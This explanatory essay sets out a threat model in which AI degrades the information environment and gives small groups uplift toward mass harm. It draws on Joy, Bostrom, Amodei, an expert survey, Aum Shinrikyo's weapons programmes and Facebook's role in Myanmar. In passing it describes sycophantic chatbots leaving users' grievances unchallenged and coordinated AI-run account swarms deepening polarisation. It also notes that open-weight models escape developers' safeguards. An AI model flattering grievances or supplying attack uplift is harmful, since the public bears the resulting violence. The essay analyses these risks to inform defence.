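# How AI Could Move and Equip Small Groups to Cause Mass Harm

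## The threat model and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) could add to the danger of mass violence without doing any physical damage itself. AI systems already influence what people believe and what they can find out, so they could lead more people to want harm on a very large scale and help more of them learn how to cause it. This account is a threat model, meaning that it sets out who might cause a harm and by what steps. It is not a forecast, since any of the steps may turn out to be rare or very hard. The writers who developed the idea emphasize different steps.

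In this threat model, a small group is anything from one person to an organisation without a state's resources, including lone attackers, cults and insurgent movements. Mass harm means deaths or damage on a scale that once required an army or a state. Most terrorist attacks fall far below that scale, so evidence about the model has to come largely from smaller events.

### The chain

The model has six links:

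1. AI changes the information environment, which is everything through which people learn and form beliefs: media, feeds, search, chatbots and other people.
2. Some people come to want mass harm.
3. They gain the knowledge and skill to cause it.
4. They obtain materials.
5. They act.
6. Society responds, well or badly.

An information environment is degraded when it becomes worse at keeping beliefs true or dangerous know-how scarce. AI can affect both. A chatbot is a program that converses using a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. It can mislead its user through error or sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and it may leave a grievance or a delusion unchallenged. AI swarms could affect a whole public. These are groups of many AI-run accounts that keep separate identities and coordinate towards one aim. They might, for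 instance, deepen affective polarisation, which is people's dislike of those who support the opposing political side.

In the threat model, motivation means the wish to cause harm together with the resolve to act on it. Many people hold false beliefs or political dislikes without either, let alone a wish to kill large numbers of people. The model therefore depends heavily on the step from bad information to motivation, which is hard to observe.

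Knowledge is also distinct from skill. Knowledge consists of facts, plans, instructions and other things people can pass on as text. Skill is practical ability gained by doing, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had the will and the knowledge but not enough skill. Because a chatbot works mainly in text, it would probably help more with knowledge, but it might replace some of the practice by answering questions when the work is going wrong.

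AI's contribution is its uplift, or how much more a person achieves with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have used. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some novices AI help in a laboratory and comparing their results with those of novices without it.

Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. These include refusals, filters, account bans and reports to police. Several of them depend on the developer running the model, so they do not apply when someone else runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter. The developer cannot recall those files once they are released.

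Materials are a different sort of obstacle, because text cannot replace a substance or a machine. Someone has to sell them, so sellers and police can watch for suspicious orders. The information environment matters again after an attack, because people also rely on it to hear warnings and decide whether to believe them. The same attack could do more harm where the public distrusts its health authorities.

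An attack requires motivation, knowledge, skill, materials and action. It does not require AI, because people have wanted and attempted mass harm without it. Under this threat model, AI makes a small group more likely to meet several of these requirements.

### How this danger differs from rogue AI and from state power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes five dangers that people often conflate. He published the essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The five dangers are AI systems that themselves turn against people, misuse for destruction by rogue actors such as terrorists, misuse for seizing power by a dictator or a company, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

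When an AI acts against people, the problem is the system's own dispositions, and the remedies lie largely in how developers train and monitor it. In the chain above, by contrast, the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. Amodei explicitly separates the two problems by assuming, before he discusses terrorists, that developers have already solved the problem of rogue AI.

A state's use of AI also differs because states already have laboratories, soldiers and money. AI adds to the power they hold, whereas it may give a small group expertise it never had. States also have territory and populations to lose, so others have some means of deterring them. This threat model covers only part of what concerns Amodei, who worries "likely substantially more" about the seizure of power than about destruction by small groups.

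The chain also joins two things that Amodei's essay discusses separately. He discusses terrorists' access to expertise under misuse for destruction. He discusses AI propaganda, and the psychological hold that chatbots have on some users, under the seizing of power, as a tool that a government might use against its citizens. In the chain, the same influence on beliefs can come earlier, and it can contribute without being part of anyone's plan if it leaves a few more people wanting to do great harm.

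### From Joy to Amodei

The idea predates chatbots and appears in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, had required rare raw materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He expected the new technologies of the twenty-first century (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) to need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would amplify it, because an organism or a tiny machine can copy itself, while a bomb goes off only once.

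Joy expected the materials link in the chain to stop being an obstacle, which would leave knowledge as the barrier. He said little about how people would get that knowledge, but he saw why the barrier had worked so far. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people over a 17-year bombing campaign, and Joy remarked that the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

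The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned this kind of worry into a general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists had done the work. Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and at governing itself. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that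 it is false.

One part of the threat is the "apocalyptic residual", Nick Bostrom's term for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Their possible motives, he suggests, include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. The danger depends on how far this group overlaps with the "empowered actors", who have the means to act. How large an overlap the world can survive depends on the technology. If a semi-skilled team of five could build one crude nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, release something that kills billions, one success would be enough to destroy civilisation.

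Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. This is far above mass harm as defined here, so his conclusions may not fully apply to it. He focuses almost entirely on ability and treats the residual as a roughly fixed feature of human variety. But he adds that an act becomes more likely once it is culturally familiar, as it would be everywhere after a first attack, which means that action feeds back into motivation in the chain.

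He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the residual might cut the risk from an easily used black-ball technology by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one willing person, a thousand or a hundred thousand. If each tenfold step in the range of possibilities is equally likely to contain the threshold, halving the number of willing people is a change of only about 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2). That is 5 per cent of a range six steps long and 10 per cent of a range three steps long. By the same reasoning, a tenfold rise in willing people would be a change of one whole step, a sixth to a third of the range, which is much less than a tenfold rise in risk.

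In a blog reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an empirical premise that often accompanies Bostrom's argument. He notes that many people in technology say small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the chain. The lack of a past trend would not settle what happens when a new source of expertise arrives, but it means the case for the model rests more on mechanism than on a record of rising harm.

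Joy and Bostrom say little about where motives come from. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, come closer to addressing motive, the first link of the chain. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's notion of an existential risk factor, a situation that may not itself threaten humanity's long-term potential but raises the probability of a catastrophe or weakens the ability to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example. They hypothesize that the effects researchers had already documented AI having on power and the security of information can act as risk factors, even without human-level AI.

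Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also repeat a distinction between misuse, accident and structural risks. Misuse risks come from deliberate harmful use of AI, accident risks come from faults in a system, and structural risks arise when a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". The chain begins as a structural risk, with nobody intending the change in what people believe, and becomes a misuse risk when somebody asks for help with an attack. The paper describes causal pathways but doesn't estimate their strength, so it shows that the early links are conceivable but not how much they matter.

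A related idea is polycrisis, in which several crises worsen one another and do more damage together than they would separately. A polycrisis version of the threat model emphasizes society's response. An attack during a war or a pandemic, on a public that no longer believes official warnings, would do more harm than the same attack in a calm year, and the resulting fear and blame could give people new motives to attack.

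Amodei quotes Joy at length and adds a way for unskilled people to get expert help, which Joy's account lacked. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, and such a person rarely wants to kill strangers. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill usually lacks the ability. He considers exceptions rare and names Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He argues that AI would give this ability to people without the education and temperament that usually accompany it and restrain its use.

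He worries that a chatbot could supply skill as well as knowledge. He imagines one leading an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helping when something fails, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer. As evidence, he reports Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic was assessing its own product, which gave it unusual access but also a stake in how people see the result, so independent trials matter a good deal here.

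### Willing and able: an example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument about motive and ability. If 1 person in a million is willing to cause mass harm and 1 in 10,000 is able to, a country of 100 million people has 100 willing people and 10,000 able ones. If willingness and ability are independent, meaning that neither predicts the other, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 100 × 1/10,000, or 0.01, which is an average of one person per hundred such countries.

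If AI makes 1 in 100 people able and willingness stays the same, the expected number of people who are both willing and able becomes 1. If a degraded information environment also makes people ten times as likely to be willing, the number rises to 10. The two changes multiply, which is the main reason for treating them as parts of one model.

Amodei claims that people willing to cause mass harm are less likely than others to have the ability. Suppose they are a tenth as likely, so that only 1 in 100,000 of them has it. The starting number of people who are both willing and able then falls to 0.001. If AI multiplies everyone's chance of having the ability by the same factor, the willing remain a tenth as likely to have it, and the number rises to 0.1. If AI removes their disadvantage entirely, the number rises to 1, a thousandfold increase, compared with a hundredfold increase when willingness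 and ability are independent.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Willing people | Share of the willing who are able | Expected number who are both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, before AI | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Independent, ability spreads | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Independent, ability spreads and willingness rises tenfold | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
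| Willing less often able, before AI | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Willing less often able, gap remains | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Willing less often able, AI closes the gap | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number of dangerous people, and assumes that people become willing and able independently of one another. When λ is 0.01, halving the number of willing people halves the chance that a dangerous person exists, from 1 per cent to half a per cent. When λ is 10, the same halving leaves the chance above 99 per cent. Efforts to reduce motivation therefore lower the risk almost proportionally while ability is scarce, but hardly at all once it is common. This helps explain Bostrom's doubt about changing motives, since he was writing about a world in which ability is common.

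The danger also depends on who becomes willing. In the country before AI spread any ability, the 100 willing people are a tenth as likely to be able as everyone else. If 900 ordinary people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able, also become willing, the expected number of people who are both willing and able rises from 0.001 to 0.091. A tenfold rise in willingness produces a 91-fold rise in danger, with no change in anybody's skill, because the newcomers include some of the competent people who used to hold back. Amodei's essay concentrates on AI giving skill to malicious people, but the negative correlation between skill and malice would also break if skilled people became malicious. A degraded information environment could in principle cause that without any uplift.

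Nobody has established how large the gap is or whether AI would close it. Amodei raises what he calls the best objection, which is that a model may be useful for an attack in principle while the people who want to attack never use it that way. Many violent people have military fantasies that a disease would not satisfy. They may fear infection or want particular victims, and most of them lack the patience for a process that takes months. In the example, patience is part of ability. A chatbot may not supply it, in which case part of the gap would remain and the number would stay closer to 0.1 than to 1.

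He replies that this is weak protection. Motives change, ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 have shown patience, and the rare combination has to occur only once. Yet he thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as one became widely possible, and expects the danger to build up over millions of people and some years. The objection seems to apply most to lone and unstable attackers and least to organised groups, which can enforce discipline.

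The example also fits groups poorly because it counts individuals who are both willing and able, whereas an organisation can combine one member's resolve with another's training. Even someone who is both willing and able still has to obtain materials and then act. If only 1 in 10 such people did so, each expected number in the table would be a tenth as large.

### False content and true content

The threat model contains a tension because the public is misled by false information, while attackers need accurate information to succeed. If AI fills the information environment with errors, voters may form false beliefs about vaccines or a neighbouring people, but anyone looking for attack instructions will encounter errors too. These errors can hinder attackers. They should most hinder the unskilled people Amodei fears AI will make more capable, because those people cannot tell a sound instruction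 from a confidently stated mistake.

The tension eases a little because the same person can be badly misinformed about politics and well informed about engineering. Someone who believes that a hidden enemy controls the government may never meet a test that would prove the belief wrong, so a false belief that supplies a motive can last for years. A faulty procedure fails when someone follows it, and a person with the patience to try again and the skill to see what went wrong tends to find the error.

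The same chatbot might be accurate on technical matters, where developers can check its answers, and sycophantic about its user's grievances, where checking is harder. It is therefore a mistake to treat a degraded information environment as one quantity that goes up or down. Keeping beliefs true can conflict with keeping dangerous know-how scarce, because a more truthful chatbot would help the public form better beliefs but would also give an attacker better help unless its safeguards held.

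Bostrom regards censorship of true but dangerous content as a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what a government suppresses. It may still be worthwhile if it buys time for other defences, such as controls on materials.

### What a panel of experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to put figures on the parts of the model. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

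For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts assigned the catastrophic level an average of 21.0 per cent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 12.8 per cent for false or misleading information. If companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm fell to 12 per cent.

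All the experts were separately asked to name the three risks that worried them most. Of these experts, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1 per cent chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6 per cent chose loss of consensus reality, the category closest to a polluted information environment. These percentages measure how many experts chose each risk, not how probable it is, so the 21.6 is not comparable to the 21.0.

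The 21.0 per cent is an average of personal beliefs among people who chose to rate that subject, with a 95 per cent interval from 15.1 to 27.5. It covers more than the chance of a million deaths, since a run of cyberattacks costing 100 billion dollars would also count. It also covers more than small groups, because the heading includes everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone user of a commercial chatbot. The entry for false information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate propaganda falls under another heading. The experts rated each risk separately. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the risks overlap and interact, but they did not ask how much polluted information would raise the chance of an attack, which is the connection claimed in the chain.

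These estimates are also open to doubt. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of risk specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe far more strictly, as about 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the period to 2030.

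## Aum Shinrikyo: will and knowledge without enough skill

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that attempted mass murder with biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. It had money, premises, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, while its chemical weapons killed more than twenty people and injured thousands. The case is a baseline for the threat model because it shows how far a determined small group got without help from AI.

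*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote it with Sageman and other colleagues, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it. Philipp Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before. The prison interviews began in 2008, according to Fox News, so the study relies partly on prisoners' memories of events more than a decade earlier.

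### How an inner circle came to want mass death

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek, it was peaceful at first and attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose and spirituality. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan.

As early as 1985, Asahara predicted an apocalypse and said that he and his followers would help avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only cult members would survive. Eventually he decided that the cult should hasten it by attacking the public.

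Violence inside the cult grew over the same years. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual exercise, and Asahara, who feared attention from the authorities, had the body burned in secret. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek argues that each crime lowered the participants' inhibition against the next and, by incriminating them, made it harder for them to leave. According to the CNAS study, whose main observations Wittes (2011) reprints in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, leaders who had turned to violence readily drew other leaders in, and persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents.

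Bleek thinks the cult turned to mass attacks because of the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won only a token number of votes. But the killings had begun the year before, and Asahara had already asked his disciples to name the most potent poison when he was planning the lawyer's murder. The defeat may have done more to widen his choice of victims than to make him willing to kill.

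Most members probably never wanted mass death. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what they were for. Senior members included a medical doctor and a man who had done doctoral studies in virology. The group seems to have produced the combination of ability and malice that Amodei considers rare, because Asahara supplied the resolve and his authority led scientifically trained members to act on it.

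### What the weapons programmes achieved

The cult worked seriously on two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was the toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets. In 1993 they tried the toxin again and, in Tokyo, released material from the anthrax programme. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

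Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with better strains, he thinks, the attacks would probably have failed. Members would have struggled to grow the organisms, would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and would have spread the product so crudely that few outsiders would have become sick.

*Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, records that Asahara nearly completed a plant for making sarin, a chemical nerve agent, between November 1993 and December 1994. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a commercial dispute that involved the cult. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people died and about 140 were injured, according to trial records.

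On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, with the injury figure based on the number of victims who received benefit payments. Newer reports from The Japan Times (2025) and Jiji Press, *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026), give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Some of the difference comes from late deaths. A dozen people died that day and two more died of their injuries later, according to The World's *30 years since Japan’s worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025).

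The cult also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents. The ministry's summary of Asahara's convictions includes one man killed with the nerve agent VX and two others poisoned with it. Bleek writes that these attempts consistently failed, but the court record is the better authority here. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that Aum killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks. That death toll is well below mass harm, but few terrorist attacks injure as many people as the one in Tokyo did, and the cult aimed to do much more harm.

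### Recipes and hands-on feel

Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes when he presented the study. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. The chemists could also buy their equipment and materials on the open market. As a rule of thumb, the study suggests that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

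The "feel" Danzig described is tacit knowledge. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, a skill learned over hundreds of batches that a beginner can't get from the recipe. Work with living organisms relies heavily on this sort of judgement because organisms vary and can die or become contaminated without any obvious sign.

Kathleen Vogel studies how intelligence analysts assess biological weapons. In a 2013 lecture, which Angeli Patel wrote up, she argued that analysts often concentrate on written knowledge and overlook the tacit knowledge needed to use it. Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* lists her cases, which include Soviet work on anthrax and two experiments in synthetic genomics. Analysts who look only at the published method will tend to overrate the danger from anyone who can read it.

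Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* gives more weight to organisation, arguing that a programme's success depends on how its managers organise the work and on the social setting. She finds the same obstacles in Aum and in South Africa's programme as in much larger ones. Secrecy is a further handicap because it stops knowledge from spreading among the people who need it.

She extended the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title. A *New Scientist* review, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, describes failure as the key feature of the main biological weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, writes that audiences often asked him why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if it was so easy. His own answers had never satisfied him, but he found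 the book's account convincing.

If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, some of the skill a programme needs belongs to the team rather than to any one member. A chatbot might stand in for a missing specialist, but it can't make the members of a secretive group share what they know.

### What a patient adviser could have changed

An expert adviser who was always available, patient and willing to help would probably have prevented some of Aum's failures, but not others.

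Lack of knowledge seems to explain the least about Aum's failures. Several members had scientific training, and the cult could spend millions of dollars on its weapons. Members still had gaps in their knowledge. For example, they misjudged the wind and missed their targets. An adviser could have filled such gaps fairly quickly, because the answers are written down.

The cult's lack of skill mattered more. Two members said the anthrax team knew its strain was harmless and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering. Bleek judges that this was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities.

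An adviser could have helped Aum diagnose errors. Contamination spoiled some of the cultures, and Endo apparently had no experienced bacteriologist to consult. Amodei's comparison with technical support fits this situation well. But an adviser who communicates through text knows only what the user reports, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters. The novice still has to learn the physical work by doing it. We can't tell from Aum's history how much advice makes up for practice, which is why laboratory trials of uplift are useful.

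Poor organisation hurt the cult's weapons programmes badly, in ways that advice might not have fixed. The hierarchy gave power and resources to leaders who were badly placed to judge the programmes and who exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. For instance, members travelled to an archive in Serbia to read about machines that were supposed to cause earthquakes.

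The cult also ignored its own evidence. It tested its supposed toxin on mice, which showed no ill effects, and sprayed the product around Tokyo anyway. An adviser who said the product didn't work would have added little to what the leaders could already infer from the test. A sycophantic chatbot might have made things worse for the cult by praising the project as the subordinates did. An honest one might have helped the cult if Asahara had consulted it himself, because he would no longer have depended on flatterers for reports on the work.

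The best argument that an AI adviser would have helped Aum is that it could have provided expertise without risking secrecy by trusting another person. The leadership did most of the key work itself, which kept the programmes hidden but limited the skills available to them. A bacteriologist they approached might have refused, left or gone to the police. An AI adviser's advantage is greatest when the group runs an open-weight model itself, because no developer sees the conversation.

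Secrecy also limited the materials the cult could get, and advice can't replace those. Members avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because they feared investigators could trace a purchase.

Haste is harder to separate from the other causes. The cult moved to mass production before it had evidence that its organisms were dangerous, and it changed direction when Asahara's interests changed. Advice can't make an unwilling leader patient, but faster diagnosis would have made patience less necessary, because each failed attempt would have taken less time. The CNAS study says that "terrorists need time," which they use for trial and error, and that the police may find them during it.

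Police action disrupted the programmes even though the police were, in the study's words, "remarkably lax". When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from the anthrax work, and police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. The columnist Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes, says that no Japanese law then specifically banned making poison gas. Japan has since outlawed the production and possession of sarin and created specialist police units. A group that copied Aum today would therefore face a risk of discovery that Aum largely escaped, and a chatbot would do little to remove that risk.

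Aum had so many problems at once that fixing one might not have changed much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success takes four independent steps and the group has a 1 in 10 chance at each. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. An adviser who makes one step certain raises this to 10 in 10,000, while one who doubles the chance at every step raises it to 16 in 10,000. If the adviser can't help with two of the steps, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, doubling the chance at the other two raises it to only 4 in 10,000. Modest help throughout a project can therefore matter more than a complete answer to one problem, provided that advice helps with most of the steps.

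### How much one case can support

Writers who agree on most of the facts draw different lessons. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau infers from the failure of such a rich and motivated group that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation thinks that luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics saved many lives, and that a less crazy group could have done much more damage. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty.

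The disagreement affects what to expect from AI. If biology was the main obstacle, expertise is scarce and an adviser who supplies it could be dangerous. If the cult's irrationality was the main obstacle, the same adviser might have done little for Aum, and a disciplined group might be dangerous without one. The chemical programme somewhat supports Bucci's view, because the same erratic leadership produced a working weapon. The biological record supports Rosenau's, since years of money and effort apparently produced nothing that could hurt anyone. Bleek's middle position seems the most reasonable, but he worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, so he isn't an independent check on it. Danzig and colleagues warn that their reconstruction has gaps.

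Aum can be compared with few other cases. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Bruce Ivins, their probable sender, had professional experience that Endo lacked. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan as "mildly serious", poorly executed and without results. It also lists other reported incidents that either involved no chemical or biological agent or were inconsequential.

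This rarity could mean that very few groups want such weapons, or that some want them but expect to fail and choose guns and explosives instead. After his own programme had failed repeatedly, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If the expectation of failure helps deter other groups, a capable chatbot could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. A chatbot can change a group's plans only if the group thinks its help is worth having, so it matters that organised groups such as Boko Haram use chatbots.

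Aum was also unusually persistent, returning to these weapons after accidents, arrests and years without a casualty. Danzig and colleagues caution that a group's early failures may be a sign of later success. A less persistent group would have needed help sooner, and might have gained more from an adviser who could explain its first failure.

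## Facebook in Myanmar: social media and mass violence

Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, Facebook posts in Myanmar had called the Rohingya invaders and dogs. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted mass death but lacked the skill to cause it, Myanmar's army already had the means, so the case is mainly evidence about motivation. Although the harm was on a mass scale, a state's forces rather than a small group did most of the killing.

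### How Facebook became the internet

Military governments ruled Myanmar from 1962 to 2011 and censored every kind of publication. In 2011 about 0.23 per cent of the population used the internet. A nominally civilian government then opened up the telephone market, and by 2017 the figure had risen to 26 per cent, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), an investigation of Facebook's part in the violence. Facebook had an estimated 10 million users in the country by 2016 and 20 million by 2018.

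New smartphones generally came with the Facebook app, and shop owners often set up a profile for the customer. In 2016 Facebook and a state telecommunications agency launched a basic version that people could use without paying for data. Many people came to use the site to read news, buy and sell goods, and search for information. CyberScoop reported that UN investigators wrote that for most users "Facebook is the Internet".

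People also had reasons to trust what they read on Facebook. The posts came from friends and relatives, and the government used the site for official announcements. After five decades of censorship, few users had much practice in judging claims online, and they had few other sources to check a rumour against. The *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR, reports that people in rural areas and people with less education were more vulnerable to hate speech and misinformation.

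### Monks, generals and covert accounts

Anti-Muslim hatred in Myanmar predated Facebook. The authorities had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades, and in June 2012 a crowd in Rakhine took ten Muslims off a bus and beat them to death. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, noticed inflammatory posts at the time but thought too few people were online for the posts to have been decisive.

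Two years later Facebook had a clearer role. A false rumour spread online that two Muslim tea shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. U Wirathu, a well-known nationalist monk, shared it on his page and told Burmans to be ready. Two people died in four days of rioting, and the authorities blocked Facebook in the city. Wirathu belonged to Ma Ba Tha, a radical Buddhist movement whose members were among the country's most prominent Facebook users. He said in 2016 that without the internet not many people would have known his opinions.

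The army worked partly in secret. *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run a campaign against the Rohingya on Facebook for about five years. They created troll accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people would see them. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, found that the army and Ma Ba Tha together had hundreds of full-time staff for such work.

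Other officials used their own names. Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, had more than 1.3 million followers on his official page by the end of 2017. A week after the army's campaign began, he posted that "our country has no Rohingya race". The official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, regularly showed photographs of villagers allegedly killed by "extremist Bengali terrorists". "Bengali" is a common slur for the Rohingya.

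In its 2018 findings, the UN's fact-finding mission documented more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hatred of Muslims or of the Rohingya. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions rose by 200 per cent on 24 and 25 August 2017, when a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts, giving the army an occasion for its campaign. The rise shows how quickly an attack could mobilise an audience that already hated the Rohingya. But the attack could explain both the rise and the army's campaign, so this evidence doesn't establish that the group's posts caused the campaign.

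### Propaganda, ranking and too few moderators

Organised propaganda, Facebook's ranking system and weak moderation could each have contributed, and each would call for a different remedy.

State media also carried the propaganda, including a November 2016 opinion piece that called the Rohingya "human fleas". An army that wanted to justify expelling a minority would probably have used whichever medium people trusted. The army was behind many of the Facebook posts and also carried out the killings, so it is hard to show that the posts caused the violence. Both could have followed from the army's intentions, even if the posts changed few minds.

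Facebook's own contribution is to rank posts in the News Feed rather than simply list friends' posts by time. For each post a user might see, software predicts how likely the user is to react, comment or share it, and turns the predictions into a score. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Facebook earns money from advertising, so it gains when people stay longer and interact more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 5. A wedding photograph has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so its expected score is 0.15. A rumour about Muslims has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment, so its expected score is 0.34. The rumour ranks higher even if half the comments object to it. More people then see it and comment, and the writer learns what sort of post attracts a large audience.

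Facebook employees described a similar process in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the US Congress in 2021. One wrote in December 2019 that the software could count a comment expressing hatred of a post in the post's favor, and that people exploited this by posting increasingly outrageous things. The same employee reported that experiments in which the software stopped using predictions of what users would share had reduced misinformation and hate, by the company's measures.

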